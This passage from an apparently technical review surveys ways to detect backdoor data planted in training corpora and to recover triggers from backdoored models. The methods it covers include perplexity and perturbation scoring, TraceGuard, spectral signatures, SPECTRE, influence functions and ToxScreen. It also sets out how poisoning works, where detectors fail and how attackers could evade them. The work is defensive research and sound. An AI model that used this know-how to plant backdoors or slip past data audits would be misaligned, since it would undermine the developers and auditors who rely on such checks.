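These are the best results for any detector of planted text in this section, but both main steps of RFTC would be hard to apply to a web corpus. A small model can approximate a translation because there are a limited number of good versions. But its continuation of a blog post would rarely match the actual text, because the post could continue in countless ways, so RFTC would flag nearly every document as suspicious. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is hard when a question has no fixed answer.

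The clustering step needs enough planted examples to form a clear group. When the team ran it without the first step on 10,000 examples, it flagged no ordinary examples when 2 or 5 percent of the data was planted, but 23 to 44 percent of them when 1 percent was. On one complete translation dataset, it ran out of memory on a machine with 256 gigabytes.

RFTC also tends to flag some examples even in clean data, because it treats every cluster but one as planted. It removed 0.04, 4.7 and 9.4 percent of the three datasets that had no planted examples. An auditor can spot this failure by reading the flagged clusters. A planted cluster should contain a shared, out-of-place response, while a harmless one might contain standard phrases from meeting minutes.

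### Stability under small edits

Peng, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Samples Detection Based on Perturbation Discrepancy Consistency in Pre-trained Language Models*, proposed a detector called NETE that examines how a text's probability changes when someone edits it. The software hides about 10 percent of the words, at most two in a row, and has a language model fill the gaps. It does this about 50 times. A second model then computes the probability of the original and of every edited version:

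d = log p(original) − average of log p(edited versions)

NETE scales d by how much the edited versions differ from one another, and flags the text if the result is below a threshold.

Ordinary writing tends to become noticeably less probable when random words change. For example, a sentence might have a log probability of −60 and its edited versions an average of −72, so d is 12. The log probability falls less for a sentence that a trigger has already made awkward. It might go from −90 to −95, so d is 5. Like a perplexity filter, the method assumes that planted text is less natural than ordinary text, but it compares each text with variants of itself, so a text about an obscure subject isn't suspicious merely because it is hard to predict.

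The table gives the probability, in percent, that NETE ranks a random planted example as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. Guessing would give 50.

| Type of trigger | News about COVID-19 | Offensive posts | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 83 | 65 | 75 |
| Added sentence | 76 | 80 | 71 |
| Sentence structure | 89 | 98 | 95 |
| Writing style | 78–96 | 66–87 | 88–96 |

NETE did better than the other methods Peng and colleagues compared, including ONION. But if a method's scores for planted and ordinary texts followed bell curves of equal width, a method with a ranking score of 83 percent would catch about 38 percent of planted texts at a false-positive rate of 5 percent. At the same false-positive rate, a method with a ranking score of 65 percent would catch about 14 percent, and one with a ranking score of 98 percent would catch about 90 percent.

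An auditor also has to set the threshold without knowing what the planted text looks like. When the researchers set it from 200 known examples with rare-word triggers and then looked for the other types, most of NETE's advantage disappeared. It averaged 0.77, compared with 0.76 for ONION.

The method is slow too. It computes about 51 probabilities for each text, while a perplexity filter computes one, and it also has to fill in the gaps. Processing 5,000 ordinary Yelp reviews took about 250 seconds on average on one graphics chip. At that speed, the chip would need 16 years to process 10 billion documents of the same length, although a large developer could divide the work among thousands of chips.

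### Agreement among several rankings

No single measurement detects every kind of planted example, and unusual but harmless examples can score highly on any measurement. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) therefore combined several measurements in a detector for images paired with text. They assumed that planted examples must have something in common to change a model, even if each looks normal on its own.

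TraceGuard uses an existing model to turn each image and text into a representation, then finds each example's ten nearest neighbours among the images and, separately, among the texts. In ordinary data, similar images tend to have similar captions. If planted examples attach the caption "a lighthouse" to pictures of cats, their image neighbours will be cats and their text neighbours will be lighthouses. Four of TraceGuard's six measurements look for such mismatches. The fifth counts how often the example's phrases occur elsewhere in the dataset, and the sixth checks whether removing a phrase makes the text fit the image better.

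The software combines the measurements into five rankings and counts how many of them place an example in their top 10 percent. It then has to decide how much to remove, because nobody has told it how much of the data is planted. For each possible cut-off, it computes

score = p × (c − 2)

where p is the share of the dataset above the cut-off. The contrast, c, is the average count among the examples above it minus the average among the rest. Suppose the top 5 percent of examples have a contrast of 3.7 and the top 10 percent have a contrast of 2.6. The scores are 0.085 and 0.06, so TraceGuard would choose 5 percent. It finally adjusts the selection by looking for uncommon phrases that the suspicious examples share, or for a sharp drop in the measurements.

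Across 19 attacks, TraceGuard had an average recall of 98.4 percent and an average false-positive rate of 5.4 percent. The next best filter had a recall of 46.9 percent and a false-positive rate of 23 percent. TraceGuard's recall was at least 90 percent for every attack, and its false-positive rate ranged from 0 to 16 percent. In 13 of the 19 cases, the attack's success measure was at most 1 percent after a model was trained on the filtered data.

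However, in a separate test that varied the share of planted examples for one attack, the detector missed them at all four shares below 5 percent. For a web corpus, this result matters more than the impressive average. Attackers who knew how the detector worked could also reduce its recall, in one case to 1 percent, although this made the attack much weaker.

TraceGuard also removed 5 to 10 percent of the data in single-source datasets with no planted examples, and 20 percent when the data came from several sources. An auditor therefore can't conclude that something is wrong with a mixed corpus just because the tool removes a fifth of it. TraceGuard also doesn't work on plain text, because five of its six measurements need images.

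### Review by a language model

A language model can also check the data for suspicious text. This can work even if the planted text has no particular statistical pattern, but only if it contains something a careful reader would notice.

A reviewer model's results depend heavily on its instructions. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) tested a 14-billion-parameter reviewer on answers that models had written during reinforcement learning. The reviewer missed almost 86 percent of one kind of planted answer when it gave its verdict immediately, but only 3.75 percent when it first reasoned in writing.

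A stronger reviewer was much worse at detecting the planted reasoning traces described above. Chaudhari and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each trace's logical consistency from 1 to 10. At a false-positive rate of 2 percent, it caught 4 percent of the planted traces. At a false-positive rate of 14 percent, it caught between 18 and 41 percent, depending on how the planted material was inserted into the trace. The planted traces led to correct answers, so they contained little faulty reasoning for a reviewer to detect.

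Draganov and colleagues also used a cheaper procedure in which GPT-5.1-mini read 1,000 examples, listed suspicious themes, and then removed examples that matched them. Like their word-frequency filter, it stopped standard attacks but not the subtler one. In the imaginary corpus, a random sample of 1,000 documents would almost certainly contain none of the 250 planted ones, so the model would have no theme to look for.

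Screening a whole corpus with a language model takes a lot of compute. A model performs roughly two operations per weight for each token it reads, and six for each token it trains on. A reviewer model with 14 billion weights would therefore need about 2.6 × 10²³ operations to read the corpus's 9.3 trillion tokens, about as much as training a model with 7 billion weights on 6.2 trillion tokens. The reviewer would need more compute if it also wrote out its reasoning.

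### What the error rates mean for a corpus

If a text detector performed as well on a web corpus as TraceGuard did on its image datasets, which is an optimistic assumption, it would correctly flag 246 of 250 planted documents in a corpus of 10 billion. It would also flag 5.4 percent of the ordinary documents, or about 540 million. Only about one flag in 2.2 million would be correct, and reading all the flagged documents at one a minute would take over a thousand years.

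The false-positive rate is the obstacle. Even perfect recall would add only four correct flags. For half the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag at most about one in 40 million ordinary documents. Confirming a rate that low with 95 percent confidence would require running the detector on about 120 million ordinary documents without a false alarm.

An auditor could apply several detectors and keep only the documents that all of them flag. If two detectors had these error rates and made unrelated mistakes, they would leave 242 planted documents among 29 million ordinary ones. Six such detectors would leave about 227 planted and 248 ordinary documents, few enough for people to read easily. But nobody has six good detectors with unrelated errors. Real detectors make many of the same mistakes, since a page of garbled product codes, for example, is likely to look odd by most measures.

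### Investigation and bulk removal

A detector with low precision is of little use for investigating which documents were planted, who wrote them and what they were meant to do. Low precision matters much less if the developer deletes everything the detector flags. The detector then needs enough recall to make the backdoor fail, without flagging more data than the developer is willing to lose.

Discarding 5.4 percent of the imaginary corpus would remove 540 million documents, or about 500 billion tokens. Developers routinely discard far more. The Olmo 3 team kept fewer than 4 percent of its crawled documents, and its final mix was about two-thirds the size of the remaining pool.

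In the gibberish experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 planted documents created a backdoor and 100 did not. To leave at most 100 of N planted documents, a developer needs a filter with a recall of at least 1 − 100/N. The table shows this required recall alongside the number of documents that would remain at TraceGuard's average recall and at the perplexity filter's 2.8 percent recall on exam questions.

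| Planted documents | Recall needed to leave 100 | Left at 98.4% recall | Left at 2.8% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 60% | 4 | 243 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 16 | 972 |
| 2,500 | 96% | 40 | 2,430 |
| 10,000 | 99% | 160 | 9,720 |

A mediocre detector could therefore cut 250 poisoned documents to 100, but cutting 2,500 to 100 requires a very good one. The target of 100 assumes that this many documents are harmless, as they were in the gibberish experiments, but the safe number could differ for another backdoor or a larger model.

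The calculation also assumes that all planted documents are equally effective, including those the detector misses, but this isn't always true. For one attack on image data, TraceGuard found 91 percent of the planted examples, but the attack still succeeded 79 percent of the time when Li and colleagues removed only those examples. When they removed every planted example, the success rate fell to 1.6 percent.

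If a detector with 60 percent recall missed documents independently, more than 100 of the 250 would remain nearly half the time. Recall would have to be about 65 percent to leave no more than 100 with 95 percent confidence. But planted documents often resemble one another, so a detector may catch nearly all of them or none. An average recall of 65 percent across many attacks could mean that the detector catches every document in about two-thirds of the attacks and none in the rest.

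An attacker who expects a filter can plant more documents, but this takes more work. If the filter has a recall of 98.4 percent, the attacker would have to plant about 15,600 documents to leave 250 in the corpus. By Graf and colleagues' estimate for public comments, that would mean trying about 12 million random web pages instead of 190,000. Bulk removal can therefore be worthwhile even if an attack remains possible.

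Screening is worthwhile only if the detector removes a larger share of planted documents than of ordinary ones. The perplexity filters tested on exam questions and reasoning traces did not, and developers using them would have been less protected than if they had deleted the same amount of data at random. Hu and colleagues suggest a simpler alternative for anonymous web text, which is to give the doubtful source less weight. A developer who used a random half of such pages would expect to remove half of any planted documents among them, without a detector.

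Deleting flagged data can have side effects that can't be judged from the amount deleted. Li and colleagues warn that a filter may remove more from some sources than from others and so change the make-up of the dataset. A perplexity filter, for example, could disproportionately remove dialects and informal writing, much as C4's word list removed text in African American English. The developer should check what kinds of text the filter removes, and train a small model on the filtered data to see what it has lost.

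### Tests at pre-training scale

None of these tests ran the detectors on a full pre-training corpus. Li and colleagues measured TraceGuard's running time on up to about 600,000 examples, roughly 1/17,000 of the imaginary corpus. Peng and colleagues used datasets of 10,700 to 571,000 examples, and half the examples in their speed test were planted. The reviews of reasoning traces covered only 200 traces.

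Graf and colleagues came closest to real conditions with their test comments, but they tested ordinary curation filters, which are not designed to find backdoors.

Word counting and perplexity scoring would be the easiest detectors to run on a whole corpus, but they are also among the weakest. Word counting takes one pass through the data. Scoring perplexity with the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, would take less than one-hundredth as much computing as a review by a model with 14 billion weights. RFTC, the strongest text detector in tests, needs prompts with predictable responses, and its clustering step already ran out of memory on a translation dataset.

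For a realistic test, researchers would add a few hundred documents with a harmless backdoor, such as the limericks, to a copy of a real corpus. They would then let each detector discard a fixed share of the data, train a model on the rest and check whether the trigger still worked. They could repeat the detection step with little compute for many kinds of planted text, and would need new training runs only for the detectors that removed most of it.

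## Finding backdoor data with a model trained on it

Planted text may read like any other text, but a backdoor works only if the model learns to recognise its trigger. The model's representations of the planted examples then tend to have something in common, even when the texts do not. An auditor can therefore train a model on the suspect data, run the same data through it and look for examples with unusual representations.

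This method requires a training run, though a small model might be enough. Training a model with 0.6 billion weights on the imaginary corpus would take about 3.3 × 10²² operations, roughly an eighth of what the 14-billion-weight reviewer would need to read it. In the gibberish experiments by Souly and colleagues, models of this size learned the backdoor about as well as much larger ones. But in Hu and colleagues' experiments, the smallest agents rarely issued the hidden command, while the largest issued it about half the time. A small model may not learn a complicated backdoor, and then its representations would not help find the backdoor data.

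### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, introduced an early method for classifiers. In one of their tests, the planted data consisted of stop signs with a sticker on them, labelled as speed limit signs. The trained model called both these and real speed limit signs "speed limit", but it relied on different features in each case, so its representations differed. The method has four steps:

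1. Train a classifier on the suspect data.
2. Run every training example through it and record the representation in the last layer before the output.
3. Take all the examples with one label, reduce each representation to ten numbers and divide the examples into two clusters.
4. Decide whether either cluster is planted, then repeat steps 3 and 4 for the other labels.

The last step is necessary because the clustering software always produces two clusters, even from clean data. The clusters' relative sizes are one clue, since clean labels split between 50/50 and 70/30, while most labels with 15 percent planted data split 85/15. A more reliable but slower check is to train a new model without the suspect cluster and use it to classify the examples in that cluster. A model that has never trained on the mislabelled stop signs tends to recognise them as stop signs.

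The method separated planted film reviews from ordinary ones without error when about 10 percent of the reviews with the targeted label were planted. On handwritten digits, its accuracy was 99.97 percent, compared with 58.6 percent for clustering the raw images, so the learned representations helped. But in these tests, planted examples made up at least 10 percent of the examples with the targeted label, a far larger share than an auditor would expect in a web corpus.

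### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, replaced the two clusters with a score for each example. The auditor subtracts the mean representation from every representation, finds the direction in which the results vary most, and squares each example's position along that direction:

score(i) = ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)²

Here rᵢ is the representation of example i, r̄ is the mean of all the representations, and v is the direction of greatest variance, scaled to length 1.

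Suppose a dataset has 95 ordinary points and 5 planted ones, and that each representation contains only a few numbers. The ordinary points are centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 along every axis. The planted points have the same spread, but their centre is at 6 on the first axis. The mean of all 100 points on that axis is 0.05 × 6 = 0.3, and the variance is

1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 6² = 2.71

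The variance on every other axis is about 1, so v lies along the first axis. A typical planted point is 5.7 from the mean and scores 5.7², or about 32. An ordinary point scores about 1 on average, so the planted points are easy to pick out.

If only one point in 10 million is planted, it adds 0.0000036 to the variance. Even with 10 million points, chance typically moves the measured variance of an axis by about 0.0004, more than 100 times as much. The planted point would still stand out on the first axis, but the software could no longer find that axis by its variance.

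Tran and colleagues proved that the method works if the squared distance between the centres of the two groups is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the planted share and σ² is the largest variance within either group in any direction. For a share of 5 percent and a variance of 1, the condition requires a distance of at least about 11. The toy case worked with a distance of 6, so the condition is stricter than necessary. For a share of one point in 10 million and the same variance, it requires a distance of about 7,700.

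At one in 10 million, the imaginary corpus would contain 1,000 planted documents. To raise their share to 5 percent, an auditor would have to narrow the corpus to 20,000 documents without losing any planted ones. A random subset wouldn't help, because the planted share would stay about the same. In image classification, an auditor can narrow the data by label, because all the planted images usually carry the label that the attacker wants the model to give. Web documents have no such labels. An auditor could group them by topic or source, but the planted ones might be scattered across many groups.

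Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. They added 250 or 500 planted images to one label, then removed the highest-scoring images and trained a new model. In their main tests, the backdoors worked on 74 to 99.9 percent of triggered images before the removal. After it, the rate was within about one percentage point of the rate for a model trained on clean data. The method failed on the raw images, again because the planted images stood out only in the learned representations.

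The auditor has to supply an upper limit on the number of planted examples, and the procedure removes 1.5 times that many examples from every label. With a limit of 250, it discards 3,750 images, or about 7.5 percent of the dataset, to remove at most 250 planted ones.

Researchers have also applied the method to program code. In the experiments in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), every attack succeeded 100 percent of the time before any defence was applied, even with 1 percent of the data poisoned.

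### SPECTRE

The direction of greatest variance may be unrelated to the planted data. If the ordinary points in the toy case had a standard deviation of 3 on the second axis, the variance there would be 9, well above 2.71. The software would then score points on the second axis, where the planted ones look ordinary.

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) corrects for this by rescaling the representations so that ordinary examples vary equally in every direction. In the toy case, dividing positions on the second axis by 3 reduces the variance there to 1, so the first axis again has the most.

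The rescaling has to use the spread of the ordinary points alone. Using the spread of all the points would make the variance 1 on both axes and hide the planted points again. Since the auditor doesn't know which points are ordinary, SPECTRE estimates their mean and spread with statistical methods that a small share of extreme points can't distort much. It then scores each example using several high-variance directions.

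The table shows how often a trigger consisting of a single changed pixel still worked after Hayase and colleagues filtered the data and trained a new model. The clustering column gives results for a version of activation clustering.

| Planted among 5,000 | No filter | Clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 82.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 90.4% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
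| 125 | 62.7% | 84.2% | 83.4% | 0.0% |

With 125 planted images, the two older filters made the backdoor work more often. Hayase and colleagues explain that spectral filtering removed ordinary images and left the planted ones, so planted images made up a larger share of the remaining data. It is surprising that spectral filtering failed with 250 planted images, because Tran and colleagues had removed most or all of the planted images at that number. Whether the method succeeds evidently depends on details of the attack.

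SPECTRE removed all the planted images in nine further tests where those images looked correctly labelled. But even in the hardest of these tests, planted images made up about 1.2 percent of the images with the targeted label. Hayase and colleagues also used the true number of planted images to decide how many images to remove, and an auditor would have to guess that number.

### Rare examples in image-text data

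*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) reports a signal that doesn't depend on planted data being common. It studies CLIP, a kind of model that learns to match images with their captions. CLIP represents images that share a trigger as a tight group, far from everything else. In the full dataset, these images are one another's nearest neighbours. But in a small random batch, a planted image is usually the only one of its kind, so its nearest neighbours are ordinary examples far away. The method therefore depends on random subsets, which are useless for spectral signatures.

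The researchers drew batches of 2,048 image-caption pairs. When 0.01 percent of the data is planted, a batch contains 0.2 planted images on average. The simplest score for an image is its distance to its 16th nearest neighbour. A refinement, the simplified local outlier factor (SLOF), compares this distance with the same distance for each of its neighbours:

SLOF(q) = average of d(q) / d(o), over the 16 nearest neighbours o

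Here d is the distance from an example to its own 16th nearest neighbour. If this distance is 60 for a planted image and 30 for each of its neighbours, the image scores 2. An ordinary image in an evenly filled region scores about 1.

Huang and colleagues tested ten attacks on CC3M, a dataset of captioned web images, 2.3 million of which were still online. The planted examples made up 0.01 to 0.1 percent of the data, about 230 to 2,300 image-caption pairs. The table gives the probability that each detection method ranks a random planted example as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, for two kinds of image model. Cognitive Distillation finds the smallest part of an image that preserves the model's output. Anti-Backdoor Learning flags examples on which the model has unusually low error during training, and SafeCLIP includes its own detection step.

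| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Hours to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to 16th neighbour | 97–100% | 69–100% | 0.2 |
| SLOF | 97–100% | 71–99% | 0.2 |
| SafeCLIP's detector | 46–86% | 44–92% | 0.2 |
| Cognitive Distillation | 49–100% | 8–96% | 11.2 |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 28–64% | 24–65% | 4.1 |

The results for ViT-B/16 are less consistent, partly because some attacks hardly worked on it. Huang and colleagues suggest using ResNet-50 to clean the data even if the developer will train a different model on it.

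With ResNet-50 and a small patch as the trigger, SLOF flagged 95 percent of the planted images and 0.25 percent of the ordinary ones. That is about 219 correct flags and 5,750 false ones, so one flag in 27 was correct. This is poor for an investigation but very good for bulk removal. When the researchers deleted the 10 percent of the data that a closely related method ranked most suspicious and trained new models on the rest, the attacks' success rate fell from between 67 and 100 percent to below 1 percent for seven of nine attacks. For the other two, it fell to 10 and 15 percent. The new models classified ordinary images about as well as the original ones. For the patch trigger, deleting 1 percent of the data was enough.

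The method can fail when planted data is common. When 10 percent of the data is planted, a batch contains about 205 planted images, so a planted image's 16 nearest neighbours are mostly planted too. SLOF's ranking score fell to 63 percent in this case, but using 256 neighbours restored it to nearly 100 percent.

Scoring the dataset took about 15 minutes on four A100 chips. At that speed, 10 billion pairs would take about 4,300 chip-hours, which a large developer could easily afford. These figures don't include training the model that supplies the representations, which took about 100 chip-hours for CC3M.

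Huang and colleagues also ran a detector on CC3M without planting anything in it. The detector gave high scores to placeholders for images that were no longer available, and to similar pictures of birthday cakes, which appeared 798 times with the same caption and made up about 0.03 percent of the data. The team used optimisation to produce a cake-based pattern from each of two models, their own and a public one trained on a larger dataset. When they added the patterns to unrelated photographs, their own model matched 92 percent of the photographs with the cake caption, and the public model matched 99 percent.

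They conclude that the repeated pictures accidentally created a backdoor. For comparison, they repeated the optimisation for a caption about sharks, and the resulting patterns worked only 45 and 13 percent of the time. But they started the cake pattern from an actual cake picture and the shark patterns from random values, so the comparison somewhat overstates the difference.

All of these tests used planted images, and planted text could be harder to find. For example, Draganov and colleagues planted fine-tuning text that kept its effect despite all 11 data-level defences they tried.

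### Data attribution

With data attribution, an auditor starts from something the model did and estimates which training examples contributed to it. The direct way is to remove one example, train the model again and compare the results, but this takes a training run for every example. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining:

influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example and q is the output the auditor wants to explain. The gradient ∇L(z) lists, for each weight in the model, how quickly the error on z would change if that weight increased slightly. The Hessian, H, is a table showing how the gradients change as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the importance of weights that can't change much without raising the error on the rest of the training data.

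Suppose a model has two weights, and ignore H for now. If q has the gradient (3, 4) and a training example has (4, 3), the influence is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, so training on that example also reduces the error on q. For an example with the gradient (4, −3), the influence is zero.

H has one entry for every pair of weights, or 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion weights, so researchers have to approximate it. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) compares three approaches. GradSim leaves H out and compares compressed gradients directly. TrackStar estimates H from how the gradients vary together, and K-FAC represents each layer's part of H as a product of two much smaller tables.

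Even with these approximations, attribution takes a lot of compute at the scale of pre-training. Computing a gradient takes about as much work as training on the same text, so scoring a whole corpus takes roughly as much compute as one training pass through it. TrackStar and K-FAC need another pass to estimate H. *Influcoder* (2026) proposes training a small model to imitate the influence rankings of a larger one, which could reduce the compute needed. *dattri-LLM* (2026) provides a software library for attribution with large models.

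Sindlinger and colleagues reduced computation by scoring only a sample of about 5 million sentences. Sampling would probably miss rare planted data. A random sample of 5 million documents from the imaginary corpus would have only a 12 percent chance of including any of the 250 planted documents. An auditor would have to score the whole corpus or first narrow it down with a search.

To check whether influence functions find the right examples, the team trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus with all the sentences that had a certain property removed. They used only test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, so the removed sentences were probably responsible for the difference. They trained their largest models on 5.6 billion tokens.

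For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86 percent of the ten most influential training sentences had the right property. For words such as "himself" and "herself", the share was at most 30 percent, while BM25, a standard keyword-ranking method, scored 100 percent. For facts, the best result was 35 percent in one corpus and 26 percent in another. K-FAC was the most consistent of the three approximations.

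Many of the other high-ranking sentences were still relevant. For facts in Wikipedia, 66 percent of K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two things that the fact connects, such as Paris but not France. An auditor who deleted the top ten as the source of a behaviour would therefore often delete related text that did not cause it. These rankings also relied on comparing a training sentence's influence on a correct sentence with its influence on a nearly identical wrong one. For some grammatical properties, the method worked much worse without this comparison.

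Other evidence is mixed. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that BM25 beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and loses on others. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effect of removing or reweighting the data. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites evidence that influence functions are unstable and inaccurate in larger networks, and proposes tracing bad behaviour through a model's representations instead.

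High-influence documents are therefore best treated as leads, which an auditor can test by changing the data and retraining the model. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) does this to check which examples shape particular components inside a model.

Attribution also can't begin until the auditor has seen the hidden behaviour, which normally requires knowing a trigger. If the trigger is an exact phrase, searching an index of the training data for it takes much less compute than attribution. Attribution is most promising when the planted documents share little wording with the output they cause.

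### The indistinguishability argument

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no method can detect backdoor data in general, because a trigger is a feature of the data that a model has learned to use. In one demonstration, they pasted hats onto training pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to other pictures then made the model more likely to classify them as cats. A dataset could also contain many photographs of cats in hats for innocent reasons, and it might be impossible to distinguish the two cases from the images alone.

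Some triggers work without planted data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a model trained on ImageNet, a standard image dataset, classify the picture as a tennis ball. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) argues that most known kinds of planted backdoor have natural counterparts in models trained on clean data. The birthday cakes in CC3M may be another example.

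Every detector therefore relies on an assumption about the planted data, the ordinary data or both. Activation clustering and spectral signatures assume that the model's representations separate planted data from ordinary data. Other methods assume that the trigger is small, or that training on planted examples doesn't help a model classify ordinary ones. A detector can fail without warning when its assumption doesn't hold.

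Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define the strength of a feature as

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

where g(k) measures how confidently a model gives examples with the feature their training labels when k other examples with that feature are in the training data. If confidence rises from 30 to 34 percent when the number of planted images goes from 10 to 11, the strength is 4 points. One more picture containing sky makes almost no difference, so sky is a weak feature. The researchers defend the assumption by pointing out that if some other feature were stronger, it would itself make a better trigger, and a detector would have no reason to prefer the planted one.

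Estimating strength this way took 100,000 training runs for each of eight tests on CIFAR-10, with each run training a small classifier on a different random part of the data. The team used the results to estimate how much each image affected the model's output on every other image, then searched for groups of images that strongly reinforced one another. They deleted the most suspicious 10 percent of the data, or 20 percent in one test.

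The models classified 11 to 76 percent of triggered images correctly before the deletion and 83 to 85 percent afterwards, which is close to their accuracy on ordinary images. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points. The team ran SPECTRE in six of the tests, and it never raised accuracy on triggered images by more than 10 points, despite its near-perfect results in Hayase and colleagues' experiments. An older method, which assumes that planted examples don't help with ordinary ones, did slightly better than the new method in six of the eight tests but much worse in one.

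The new assumption also failed at first in one test with 5 percent planted data. Half of the planted images were enough to establish the backdoor fully, so adding one more changed nothing and the measured strength was close to zero. The researchers fixed this by training on random samples of 30 percent of the data instead of 50, but an auditor who didn't know about the planted images might not have noticed the problem.

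One reply to the argument is that a detector can be useful without working in general, as long as its assumption is realistic. Researchers can sometimes prove what an assumption guarantees. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* studies models trained on data from many separate contributors, and proves that a defence using SPECTRE prevents backdoors in a simplified setting. An auditor still has to judge whether the real data resembles that setting.

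A developer may also not need to know whether anyone planted a trigger. If repeated cake pictures let people control a model's output, removing most of the copies makes sense whoever put them there. But this reasoning doesn't apply to features the model needs. For example, antlers can act as a natural trigger for "deer", but deleting every picture with antlers would make a model worse at recognising deer.

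The argument also applies only to what can be learned from the examples themselves. Provenance can distinguish documents that look equally ordinary, for instance if 250 pages with the same odd phrase all appeared on newly registered websites in the same week.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows in theory that a malicious trainer can produce a backdoored model that looks exactly like a clean one. An outsider who can only add documents to a corpus has much less control, so the result doesn't show that planted data can be hidden equally well.

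## Tracing a suspect model back to its data and acting on the result

An investigation can also begin with a suspect model, such as one that a company downloaded from a publisher it knows little about, or an agent that ran a command nobody asked for. If the auditor can find the input that triggers the behaviour, they may be able to find the documents that taught it by searching the training data for that text.

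### Searching a model for its trigger

Trigger recovery is the search for the input that sets off a model's hidden behaviour. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models for comparing recovery methods. The team fine-tuned six open assistants with 1 to 70 billion weights, usually on data with 10 percent planted examples. The hidden behaviour was to comply with harmful requests, label them as safe, write in a strongly negative tone or disparage one famous person. The team also fine-tuned a clean version for every configuration.

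The defender in the benchmark has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but doesn't have the training data or a clean version of the model. The defender also doesn't know whether there is a trigger, or what it is.

The simplest method, which also worked best, was to insert each candidate trigger into about 150 prompts and count how often the hidden behaviour appeared. The candidates were about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary, plus the real trigger. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17, which would almost never happen by chance.

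A real auditor would have a harder job, because the researchers included the trigger in the list of candidates and put each candidate where the trigger had been in training. Testing 24,000 single tokens on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million responses, and testing every two-token phrase made from them would take 86 billion.

Three other methods use the model's gradients to adjust a short string step by step until the unwanted behaviour becomes more likely. They never recovered a trigger, but they did find jailbreaks, which are strings that defeat a model's refusals even though nobody planted them.

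Jailbreaks also cause false alarms in the simple method, and their number varies by model. In one version of Llama 3.1 8B, the trigger ranked first with a success rate of 97 percent, but half of the other candidates succeeded at least 53 percent of the time. In a Qwen3 4B model that classified requests as safe or unsafe, 97 percent of random candidates changed the label, so the trigger's first-place rank was uninformative. In another Qwen3 4B model, the trigger ranked 345th.

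Hughes and colleagues propose a second measurement to separate the two. They first measure how strongly the model's representation of a prompt points in the direction associated with refusing. They then calculate σ, the largest effect that a small change in the input can have on the way this measurement depends on the model's weights. For a candidate c, they compute

ρ(c) = σ(prompt with c) / σ(prompt without c)

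σ is large when the model refuses a prompt, and it falls when a trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism. If it falls from 10 to 2, ρ is 0.2. The team kept only candidates with a success rate of at least 30 percent and a ρ of at most 0.8, which removed most of the false candidates and kept nearly all the planted triggers. However, the chart behind this result averages the triggers for each model size over several kinds of attack, so it could hide individual triggers that the rule would miss.

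Some triggers are concepts with no fixed wording. One model learned to respond to various ways of referring to Joe Biden, but the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the behaviour, in up to 97 percent of tests. These extra triggers make it easier to find a phrase that sets off the behaviour, but harder to tell which phrases someone planted.

Poisoning also had side effects. On three tests of general ability, the backdoored models stayed within about 2.5 percentage points of the clean versions. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions, scores moved by as much as 10 points, falling in models trained to stop refusing and rising in models trained to write negatively. Hughes and colleagues suggest using such shifts as a warning sign, but this requires a clean version of the model, which the defender in their scenario doesn't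 have. They also consider a model suspicious if almost any string can easily jailbreak it. Poor safety training could also cause this, but a developer should not release such a model in either case.

### Getting a model to repeat its planted data

An auditor may be able to recover some of the planted text from the model itself. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner based on the finding that backdoored models tend to memorise planted examples more strongly than ordinary examples. When the researchers prompted such models with only the special markers that structure a conversation, the models often produced fragments of the planted data, sometimes including the trigger.

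The scanner collects this output, extracts strings that stand out and ranks them as possible triggers. A string ranks higher if the model's attention to it is almost independent of the rest of the prompt, or if it makes the model's output much more predictable. An incomplete trigger can be enough, because part of a trigger often sets off the behaviour, and in some models a single token did.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights and describes the false-positive rate as low. The scanner needs the model's weights and works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Hughes and colleagues add that the method assumes a fixed phrase at the start of the prompt. The fragments may be more useful than the trigger for tracing a backdoor to its source, since an auditor with the training data can search for them word for word.

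### Finding planted content without a trigger phrase

Sometimes a type of task triggers the behaviour, so there is no trigger phrase to recover. For example, a model might mention one country in nearly every short poem it writes but otherwise behave normally. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) look for this kind of behaviour by comparing a fine-tuned model with the model it started from.

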